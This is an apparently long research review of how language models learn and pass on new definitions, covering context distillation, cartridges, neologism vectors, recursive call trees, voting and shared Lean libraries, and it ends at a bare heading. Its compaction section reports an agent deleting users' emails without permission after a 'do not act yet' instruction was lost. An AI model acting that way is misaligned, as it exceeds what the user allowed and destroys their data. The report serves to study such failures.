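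Combining facts without writing out the steps is still hard when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on people's birth years. When a question needed one fact and there was no extra text, every model got at least 99% right. When it needed two, only the models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of the others were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

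Written reasoning helps far more than either change, and models can learn to use it with facts they were trained on. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to write down relevant facts from memory before answering. It then did about as well at drawing conclusions from two facts as it did with all the documents in its prompt. This skill also worked on the second set of categories, unlike the added consequences.

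It helped much less with reversals that had no other support. To go from a description to a name, the model can suggest names and recall what it knows about each one, which uses the direction it was trained on. This brought its accuracy well above chance, but it often made mistakes when checking its suggestions and still did far worse than with the information in the prompt.

### Following a rule or matching examples

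In some experiments, training produces more rule-like behaviour than prompting does. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested this with items that have two features. Suppose red circles and red squares are "teps" and blue squares are "lans". A blue circle is a lan if colour decides the name, which is the simplest rule that fits. Someone who goes by overall similarity has no reason to choose either name, since a blue circle shares its shape with a tep and its colour with a lan.

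Small models trained from scratch on abstract versions of this puzzle always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the models split evenly between the two answers. Models whose earlier training had required rules also followed the rule when the examples were in the prompt.

A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from its prompt, while one with a billion weights relied on similarity. Chan and colleagues did not test how the large models behave after training on the examples, so these results don't show that fine-tuning makes a large model rely more on rules. Choosing the simplest rule is also a different skill from the one Lampinen and colleagues measured, which is working out what a stated fact implies.

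Yang and colleagues' test with made-up endings shows how the use of rules in a prompt develops during training. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training snapshots, the closest example at first influenced the answer more than the attribute in the question did. Yang and colleagues found that the attribute became the stronger influence between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The model began to choose the correct form more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

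The researchers then tried to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, to use definitions given in the prompt. Training it on a billion more tokens of natural text in which authors define a term and later use it made no difference. Training on made-up documents that defined endings and then asked for them did work. Exercises based on real documents improved accuracy when a prompt gave new meanings to labels, but had no effect on the endings task. Models seem to learn to use definitions by practising, and to improve mainly on tasks similar to the ones they practised.

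### A small specialist and much larger models

In the strongest result favouring fine-tuning, its main advantage is also that it gives the model practice. Form is a programming language that particle physicists use to manipulate very large algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 4,633 examples. Most were programs that the Form software had run successfully, and about a quarter were questions and answers about the language. Training took about 35 minutes on one GPU.

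Chargeishvili compared this specialist, which was given no documentation, with much larger open models that had the first 6,000 characters of a Form guide in their prompts. The larger models included GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which each have 756 billion weights.

| Tasks | Measure | Tuned 8B model | GLM-5.2 with guide | GLM-5.3 with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 664 fully specified computations | Right output | 97.7% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
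| 100 looser instructions | Program runs | 83.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 89 of these with a checkable result | Right output | 18.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 41 tasks from a tutorial | Right output | 14.6% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 22 multi-step problems | Right output | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.1% |

The specialist's lead in the first three rows is too large to be chance. In the third row, it solved 16 tasks, while each of the GLM models solved 5. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be noise.

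The comparison favours the specialist because the 6,000-character guide is only two or three pages long, and each model had one attempt and could not run its program. Running code can greatly improve results in an unfamiliar language, as it did for Brainfuck and Cangjie.

Chargeishvili's training data suggests the same for Form. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of the larger models in the comparison, wrote candidate programs for the training set. The Form software rejected those that didn't run and returned error messages for the model to use in repairing them. DeepSeek produced thousands of working programs with many attempts and this feedback, but with a single attempt on the 100 looser tasks, only 48% of its programs ran.

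The looser instructions also left out necessary details. One was to find the coefficient of "a specific term", with no indication of which term. The reference answers came from the same kind of process as the training data, so the specialist may have learned some of that process's arbitrary choices, as Chargeishvili acknowledges. Those choices are not in the guide, so this may explain part of the specialist's lead in the third row.

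DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 must have learned some of the language Form in training, because without the guide they solved nine and eight of the 22 multi-step problems, respectively. Chargeishvili describes Form as a language that current models don't know at all, since every model tested on the 100 looser tasks without the guide scored zero. Those zeros are probably due in part to how the tasks were presented. The study covered only open models, which excludes those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

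### Why the winner changes

The amount of data matters, as Lampinen and colleagues found with an invented procedure they called "derivatoids". It resembles taking a derivative, but with different rules. An exponential bˣ becomes xᵇ, sin becomes a made-up function called "meep", and a product of u and v becomes

v·u + du·dv

where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. So 5ˣ · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 5ˣ + x⁵ · meep(x). The researchers didn't state these rules, and the model had to infer them from worked examples, either in the prompt or in training. They tested it on combinations of functions that the examples had not covered.

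Prompting generally gave better results than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more hardly changed the scores for prompting, but fine-tuning kept improving. The scoring measured how much of the text matched the correct answer. Because the first half of every answer is just the question with its two parts swapped, a model could get a fair amount of credit without learning the procedure.

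With Form, most of the gain came with the first quarter of the training examples, which raised the share of programs that ran from zero to 76.2% on an earlier version of the 100 looser tasks. The share was 83.2% with half the examples and 84.2% with all of them.

The kind of training data mattered more. A version of the specialist trained only on 2,465 fully specified computations did almost as well as the full version on tasks of that kind, but on the looser tasks only 29.0% of its programs ran, compared with 83.0% of the full version's. The guide raised the narrower version's score to 62.0%. It raised the full version's score by only five points, and the original Qwen3-8B's from zero to 34.0%.

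These figures compare a short statement of the rules in the prompt with thousands of worked examples in training. Chargeishvili did not train a model on the guide alone, or put hundreds of the working programs in a larger model's prompt. Without those tests, we cannot tell how much of the specialist's lead comes from having the information in its weights and how much from having seen so many examples.

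The type of question matters too. Practice helps a model write many correct Form symbols in a row, but it helps less with understanding what a program will do. When the specialist had to add up powers of x in a loop, its program ran but printed only x⁵, because Form overwrites the running total on each pass unless the program includes a `.sort` command between passes. On the tutorial tasks, 19 of the specialist's programs ran, and six of those gave the right result. GLM-5.2, working from the guide, got nine right out of 14 that ran, though GLM-5.3's eight out of 24 was no better than the specialist's rate.

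A stronger model can usually do more with a prompt, but size does not reliably predict strength here. With the same Form guide, 34.0% of the original Qwen3-8B's programs ran on the looser tasks, compared with 11.0% for Gemma 4, which has 33 billion weights, and 8.0% for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Changing the definitions can also reverse the ranking of a specialist and a strong general model, as it did for GPT-5.1 and the specialised provers on Tao's exercises.

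## Moving a definition from the prompt into the model

Fine-tuning on the text of a definition often leaves a model unable to reason with it, even when the same model reasons well with the definition in its prompt. Context distillation is meant to keep that ability without the prompt, by training a copy of the model to give the same answers without the definition as the original gives with it.

### Context distillation step by step

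The copy with the definition is called the teacher, and the copy without it is the student. To distil the definition of ⊛, a developer would:

1. Collect practice questions, such as "What is 3 ⊛ 4?", which a model can write.
2. Give the teacher the definition and a question, and have it write an answer.
3. Give the student the question alone, followed by the teacher's answer one token at a time. At each position, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
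4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat with more questions.

A common loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the one that Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, describe:

L = (1/N) Σₜ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Pₜ and Qₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token at position t, v runs over all possible tokens, and N is the number of tokens in the answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The loss is the average of D over these N tokens.

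Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to "7" and 10% to "12", the ordinary product of 3 and 4, while the student assigns 10% to "7" and 90% to "12". The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If training moves the student to 80% for "7" and 20% for "12", the divergence falls to about 0.04.

### From a polite assistant to whole documents

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced context distillation to make a model behave as if its prompt always began with fourteen conversations featuring a helpful, polite assistant. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. In the paper's example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't begin its next text with 64. Distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt, and people who compared the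 two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to task instructions. On ten tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 for overlap with the reference answers. The student's score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, so it gained about three-quarters of the benefit of the instructions. It also processed only about an eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

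In another of their experiments, which is closer to learning a new name, they gave each of four tasks a number and trained the student to do whichever task the number stood for. Then they shuffled the numbers and trained it again. The student got 70% right when the number matched the task. When the number belonged to a different task, it scored 16% by the original task's standard, and a low score is expected there if the student is following the number. But this worked only if each number had appeared with all four kinds of text during training. Otherwise the student still scored 61% by the original task's standard when given a different task's number, because it had learned to go by the kind of text and ignore the number. Practice questions for "star-prime" should therefore include similar questions about ordinary primes, so that the student has to pay attention to the name.

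In these early versions, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote. After training, it has to continue its own answers, which may contain mistakes that were not in the teacher's answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write the training answers and the teacher supply the target probabilities. They also swap P and Q in the formula, which pushes the student towards the teacher's most likely answers instead of making it cover all of them.

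They tested this on notes a model had written about its earlier attempts at a task. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small Qwen model solved 9.4% of games without the notes and 48.4% with them in its prompt. It solved 51.6% after the older kind of distillation and 53.9% after the new kind. The two kinds differ by only three of the 128 test games, but both did at least as well as putting the notes in the prompt.

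Facts from documents are harder to distil. Yan and colleagues stored each document in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed. They also used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to write more useful practice answers and the student to make better use of the adapters. These are average scores, out of 100, on questions about the documents:

| What the model had | Two datasets used in training | Eight other datasets |
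|---|---|---|
| No document | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Plain distillation | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| Distillation with trained teacher and student | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Document in the prompt | 46.7 | 42.5 |

The last row probably understates what a prompt can do. On one of the eight datasets, the model scored 47.6 with the document and 48.2 without it, so something other than missing information was limiting its score. The model had no extra training and had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so it may often have run out of tokens while reasoning.

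### Training on text the model writes itself

A model can also write its own training data from a passage, similar to the consequences that Lampinen and colleagues added for each document. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains the model to do this well. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, test each copy on questions without the passage, and reward the model for the set that helped most.

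Training on the passage alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding implications from the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, and adding implications from SEAL raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with implications from the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL's main weakness is that as the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

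SEAL's passages were encyclopedia text, whereas *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) included new concepts, such as "addiplication", which turns x and y into (x + y) · y. The addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. The dataset has 75 invented news items, 15 of them mathematical, and five multiple-choice questions about each item. In the best method, a model with the item in its prompt writes questions about it and then answers them. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these questions and answers, leaving out the item itself.

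For larger models, this worked almost as well on mathematics and programming as having the definition in the prompt, while training on the bare statement worked poorly. It is the most direct evidence that training can move an invented operation into a model's weights. But each item came with 1,024 practice conversations, and the test questions require only fairly direct uses of the definition, so a model could do well on them without being able to derive a result like the theorem about star-primes.

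Park and colleagues also found that the model learned almost nothing when they put the news item in front of each practice question, a failure they call contextual shadowing. Their explanation is that the model could already predict the answer from the item, so training had little left to correct. Textbooks also put a definition before its uses, and may be a poor way to teach a definition for the same reason.

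### A trained memory for one document

As a model processes a prompt, it stores vectors for each token in a KV cache, which later tokens can use. The cache needs more memory for longer prompts. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace a document's cache with a much smaller one, whose vectors they train directly while keeping the model's weights fixed. They train on questions and answers that the model writes about pieces of the document, using the same KL divergence loss as context distillation.

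Across the tests, these "cartridges" matched the quality of a full prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. One cartridge held the whole 484,000-token Kalamang grammar, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at once. With that cartridge, the model translated as well as it did with a hand-picked 60,000-token version of the grammar in its prompt.

Both the practice text and the loss mattered. A cartridge trained on the raw document could reproduce it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions. With the same practice conversations, matching the teacher's probabilities instead of just predicting the next token raised the translation score from 24.9 to 33.5.

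The main drawback is the time and computing power needed to make one. For a model with 8 billion weights, training takes about half an hour on eight H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. That is too slow for a tree of calls that introduces a term and uses it a minute later.

### A new word with its own vector

The smallest change to the model is to add one word to its vocabulary and train only that word's vector. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to store one concept in each new word. It trains the word on examples instead of a definition. The examples pair requests for, say, a "⟨new word⟩ answer" with answers that have the desired quality. Minnow also trained only vectors, but to help a model learn words in general.

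Across seven qualities such as brevity and flattery, the new words, with 2,100 examples each, closed an average of 92% of the gap between a small Gemma model's usual answers and the examples. A vector can also capture something hard to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained one to elicit answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. It succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt.

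All of these are qualities of an answer, a much looser kind of meaning than the definition of ⊛. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained vectors on definitions and found signs that a single vector may not reliably hold detailed facts. Hewitt and colleagues also let the model read the new words but not write them, so in a tree of calls the model could not use them in a message to another call.

### Comparison with the plain prompt

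| Where the meaning is | Cost per use | Drawing new inferences | Effect on older knowledge | Revising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every call processes the text | Usually good | No lasting effect | Edit the text |
| Weights | None | Depends on the practice questions | Can cause forgetting | Train again |
| Cartridge | A small stored memory | Matches the prompt on long documents | Small, and only while loaded | Train a new one |
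| New word's vector | One token | Largely untested | None when the word is absent | Train the vector again |

The time saved depends on the length of the text. For the longest documents in Yan and colleagues' tests, writing an adapter took almost 14 minutes and then saved about six seconds per question. If the two timings are comparable, it takes about 130 questions to recover the time spent writing the adapter. The definition of ⊛ is a single line, so removing it from a prompt saves almost no time. Distillation makes more sense for a whole theory, with its lemmas and examples, that thousands of calls will need.

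Interference also varies with the method. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a document in an adapter instead of a cartridge, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew. With cartridges it fell only to 54.3%. The training method matters too. On an instruction-following test, one of Ye and colleagues' models fell from 67.3% to 65.4% after the older distillation but only to 66.7% after theirs. Park and colleagues found that training on a news item sometimes made a model worse at using the same item in its prompt, although longer training often reversed this.

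Adding a new word doesn't change the model's other behaviour. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, report that it also worked better than training an adapter on the same data. But they used the same training settings for both, and the best settings for the word's single vector may be poor for an adapter.

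Anyone can read a definition in a prompt, but people can check a trained one only by its effects or by asking the model what it means. Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to describe its new words, then used the descriptions in place of the words. On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, so they were often informative. But for a word that meant "single-sentence", the model gave the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" did shorten the model's answers, from about 43 sentences to 16, though an English speaker probably wouldn't expect it to.

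### Distilling what a tree of calls has worked out

Iterated amplification uses distillation to turn a slow tree of model calls into a faster model. Developers train a new model to give the tree's answers directly, then build another tree from calls to that model, and repeat.

Suppose agents in the first tree invent star-primes and prove that each is one more than a prime. Every message about star-primes then has to include the definition or the theorem. If training put both into the next model, an agent could ask whether 1,000,004 is star-prime without including either. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's objection about agents that last only a day, because each day's agents would start with what the previous day's agents had learned.

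Training on the tree's final answers may not be enough. If none of the original questions mention star-primes, the next model can learn the answers without learning the term, so the training set needs questions that use the term without defining it. Training on complete messages from the tree could also fail, because they contain the definition, and the models in *New News* learned almost nothing from text laid out that way. Context distillation avoids this second problem by removing the definition from the student's prompt.

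Distillation also makes oversight harder. A person can find a mistaken definition by reading the message that contains it, but once the definition is in the weights, the model may rely on it in every call without stating it.

No published experiment seems to have tested this whole process with a new concept. The closest is in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), where a model explains a chess position and the positions that follow from promising moves, then combines the results into a better explanation. A chess program filters out the improved explanations that led to worse moves, and the next version of the model trains on the rest. This is a cycle of amplification and distillation, but chess already has a rich vocabulary, and few other subjects have such a reliable way to check the results.

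Other experiments each test only one step, such as distilling a model's own notes or training on invented operations that people defined. To test the steps together, researchers could have a tree develop an invented system like ⊛, distil the results into the model, and then give new calls to that model problems that use the new terms without defining them. A second group of calls would get the same problems with the definitions included. The most informative problems would be those that depend on consequences the tree never derived, since the model could answer other problems by recalling its practice questions.

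## Passing definitions through a tree of model calls

Until a model has been trained on a new concept, each call in a tree has to learn the concept from the message it receives, and each call that delegates has to explain it in the messages it sends.

Suppose the root call must find the largest pair of star-twins below 100. It defines ⊛, star-prime and star-twin for three child calls and gives each a third of the numbers. The child given 67 to 99 first proves that n is star-prime exactly when n − 1 is prime. It can then have its own children list the primes from 66 to 98, a task that uses none of the new terms. They return 67, 71, 73, 79, 83, 89 and 97. The child adds 1 to each, finds that only 72 and 74 differ by 2, and returns that pair, which is correct.

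Suppose the child skips the proof and shortens "star-prime" to "prime" when it writes to the grandchildren. They send back the same seven numbers, but this time the child picks out 71 and 73. Neither is star-prime, since 71 = 8 ⊛ 11 and 73 = 9 ⊛ 10, but the answer looks as plausible as the right one. Similarly, a grandchild asked whether 7 is "prime" answers yes, although 7 is not star-prime, since 7 = 3 ⊛ 4. The grandchild can't detect the error because the question is clear and makes sense with the ordinary meaning of "prime".

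For testing numbers, the most useful message is the lemma "n is star-prime exactly when n − 1 is prime". It is shorter than the two definitions it replaces, and the recipient can apply it to a very large number. But a call that has only the lemma can't work out which a and b give 7, or check that the lemma is correct. If the sender had written n + 1 by mistake, every call below would repeat the mistake. Adding the test case "8 is star-prime" to the message would help. It would expose that mistake, because 9 isn't prime, and would also expose the mistake of shortening "star-prime" to "prime", because 8 isn't prime.

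The first child also needs to pass the lemma back up the tree. In the design studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a child works in its own context and returns only its answer. Unless the first child returned the lemma with its answer and the root passed it on, the root's other two children would have to discover it themselves or try pairs.

### Reliability and cost

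Suppose an answer depends on 20 uses of a definition, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If each use is independently correct with probability p, all 20 are correct with probability p²⁰, which is about 36% when p is 95% and about 96% when p is 99.8%.

If errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three calls raises the accuracy of each use from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of 20 correct uses in a row from 36% to 86%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) extends voting to much longer tasks by splitting them into tiny steps and sampling answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the method remains practical when nearly one answer in ten is wrong.

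But calls that receive the same faulty message tend to make the same mistake. If a parent writes "prime" for "star-prime", three children asked about 7 will all give the same wrong answer. In the extreme case, a tree has a 5% chance of misreading the definition, and a misreading affects every use. All 20 uses are right 95% of the time, compared with 36% if errors were independent, but voting can't improve on 95% because the extra voters share the mistake.

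Real systems probably fall in between. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points of error are stable, meaning the model repeats those errors on every attempt, as models often did with redefined words. Unlimited voting could then raise the accuracy of each use to 98% at most, and 20 unrelated uses would all succeed about 67% of the time.

A common formula expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

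N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. It also reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy to make the errors more varied did not work. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. It also proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the group's vote approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A question that uses a redefined word without giving its definition can easily be one of those situations.

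Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The weaker models may explain part of the shortfall. Li and Hai (2026) show more generally, in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, that shared errors can keep the error rate above a minimum however many voters are added.

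The cost of sending definitions is easier to work out. A tree with three children per call and five levels below the root has

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 calls.

If each call receives a 500-token glossary, the tree processes 182,000 tokens of definitions. Two-thirds of those tokens go to the 243 calls at the bottom level, so giving these calls a 20-token lemma instead would cut the total to about 65,000. Each further level roughly triples the total. Still, 182,000 tokens is less than one grammar book that researchers put into a single prompt, so saving tokens is a poor reason to leave a definition out of a tree this size.

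### What survives retelling

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated texts and found that longer chains of translations distorted them more. Translation is a harsh test, though, because it replaces nearly every word at each step.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs through six model calls in sequence. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. Each call saw only the previous message and had to restate the whole brief in one of five formats, from free prose to structured data. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. All of them survived when the prompt asked for ordinary prose that conveyed every fact and copied names, numbers and codes exactly. A model with 1.5 billion weights kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

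In some of the small model's chains, Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83–100% of these chains. Nothing else in the brief could be used to work out the right name, so copying the brief faithfully meant repeating the error. A definition can include the information needed to check it, so the test case about 8 is worth the few tokens it adds.

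Summarising is riskier than relaying, because the writer has to decide what to leave out. Agent software often replaces a long conversation with a summary when it nears the model's length limit, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, put standing instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. In one experiment, the user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

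*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 81% of 269 constraints from 44 real sessions. The lower figure seems to include two simple methods that kept none of the instructions, and the conversations in two of its three settings were assembled from unrelated pieces. But even in the real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from the work it has already done, but not a forgotten prohibition.

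A definition can be lost just as easily without anyone noticing, since work on "primes" continues smoothly after "star-" is dropped. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries discard exceptions and fine distinctions first. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the standing instructions by storing them separately and attaching them to every summary. A glossary could work the same way, with each call copying the definitions word for word.

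### Rules that nobody has worked out yet

Copying helps only if some call has already stated the definition. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied agents that still had to discover the rules, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules and invented names. In the main test, eight agents played one "life" each in a changed version of the same world, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Scores ran from 0 to 5.

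When the players had a note by the world's designer, all six models averaged at least 4.61. Without any note they averaged at most 2.21. So 300 characters were enough to state the rules, and the models could act on them immediately. The notes that the agents wrote were less useful. These are the scores for GPT-6.1-sol in later lives, on the ten worlds where its chains lost most:

| What the player had | Average score |
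|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| An equally short note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. Choosing the ten worst worlds exaggerates the effect, but over all 56 worlds, access to the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

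Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. For GPT-6.1-sol, a correct fact stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, and a wrong one was corrected 16% of the time. The chains preserved conclusions fairly well but were slow to add new ones, because an observation that made no sense to one agent rarely reached the agent that could have explained it.

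A tree of calls can miss a discovery in the same way. Suppose nobody knows the rule for star-primes, and each child returns only how many it found in its range. The parent can't detect from these counts that every star-prime above 3 is even, although the full lists would make this obvious. Such patterns can still be found if the children return their raw results or store them where other calls can read them.

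### Keeping the text where every call can reach it

Recursive language models keep the original text available throughout a task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt as a variable in a Python session and at first give the model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that searches the text, splits it, sends pieces to other model calls and stores their answers in further variables. The code can also paste a definition word for word into every child call's prompt, so no call has to restate it, but the model still has to identify that the child call needs it.

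Zhang and colleagues tested different depths on 50 tasks from OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also call other models.

| Model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
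| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

GPT-5 gained much more from depth on a version that required comparing pairs of entries, where its score rose from 43.9 at depth 0 to 76.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and deeper trees gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 and found redundant calls and runaway token use.

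OOLONG tests whether a model can process a lot of text, not whether it can learn a concept from it. CL-bench comes closer to testing the latter. In *PEEK*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran recursive language models on CL-bench with and without a "context map", a note of up to 1,024 tokens about a document that several tasks share. The map records what the document contains and where, along with useful constants or earlier results. After a task, one model call extracts what the agent learned about the document and another edits the map. If the map grows too long, the system removes the least useful entries.

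| System | Tasks solved without the map | Tasks solved with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, GPT-5-mini | 14% | 26% |
| Recursive model, GPT-5.5 | 32% | 38% |
| Codex agent, GPT-5-mini | 30% | 34% |

All the CL-bench solving rates in the paper are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 tasks. If so, the largest gain is six tasks and the others are three and two, so chance could explain much of these gains. The same model also solved more tasks in Codex without a map than it did as a recursive model with a map. Gu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a run where the model reads the document directly, so it can't show whether recursion itself helps with new material.

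The map at least seems a better way to carry knowledge between tasks than the whole earlier conversation. Carrying over the conversation lowered the recursive GPT-5-mini's score from 14% to 12%. A longer map isn't always better, since doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens lowered the score on each of three sets of OOLONG tasks.

### Shared definitions in Lean

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration of a shared store. About 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 translated a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean within a week. They produced 130,000 lines of code and proved all 340 target results.

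The researchers first tried a design closer to a plain tree on a short paper. One agent wrote all the definitions and theorem statements, then prompted a separate agent to prove each theorem. They report that this did not scale beyond simple papers and book chapters because it handled context poorly. In the final system, the agents worked on a shared collection of files and could open any definition they needed. They also kept a list of problems, and other agents reviewed every change. An agent that replaced a placeholder definition with the real one could find and repair the proofs that relied on the placeholder. The two attempts used different material, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the shared files.

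An error in a shared definition can spread just as widely. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that left out a condition when it copied a rule of logic from a textbook. The rule says that anything proved about an arbitrary y holds for everything, as long as y has no special role in the rest of the argument. That condition came at the end of a long definition. Without it, one can prove that if y is prime, then every number is prime. Lean accepted the faulty rule as a definition. Agents working on a later theorem failed repeatedly and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, until a human expert traced the problem. Feng and colleagues report that agents that inherit a false statement tend to work around it instead of correcting it.

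Tests can catch such errors earlier. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes that agents apply a term to the same set of cases and rely on it only if they mostly agree. This cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. Some of the improvement is automatic, since the agents stop using the terms they disagree about. Agreement doesn't prove that the agents understood a definition correctly. If they all read "star-prime" as "prime", they would pass unless someone supplied the correct answer for 8.

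### Whether agents use what other agents have defined

A software library is a shared store of definitions. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write a useful one. In its benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, an agent designs a library from a list of required abilities, and three weaker models then use the library to write programs. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write with them.

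Each program's score is the square of the share of tests it passes, multiplied by a measure of how simple it is compared with an expert's solution. A program that passes every test but is twice as long and complex as the expert's scores 50 out of 100.

| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 |
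| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 |
| Established human library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |

A good library made programs shorter but hardly changed how often they worked. The best agent-written libraries did slightly better than the human-written ones, and the worst did more harm than good. The agents recreated the main ideas of the human library in 11 of the 15 tasks, so the scores are better evidence about organising familiar concepts than about passing on new ones.

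The programs were often longer than necessary even when the library had what they needed. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 flawed programs and attributed 64% of the excess code to library functions that were inflexible or awkward to use, and only 14% to missing abilities. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna received the human libraries and a minimal instruction to use them. It never opened the library in 24% of its attempts. It usually searched for function names it expected, so it missed functions it didn't recall.

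Better documentation and testing helped a little. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that only agents would use its libraries, and had it sketch sample programs first, include working examples and test the design on subagents. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. A call that coins a term could run a similar, smaller test by giving the definition and an example to a fresh call and checking whether that call uses the term correctly.

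### Messages or practice

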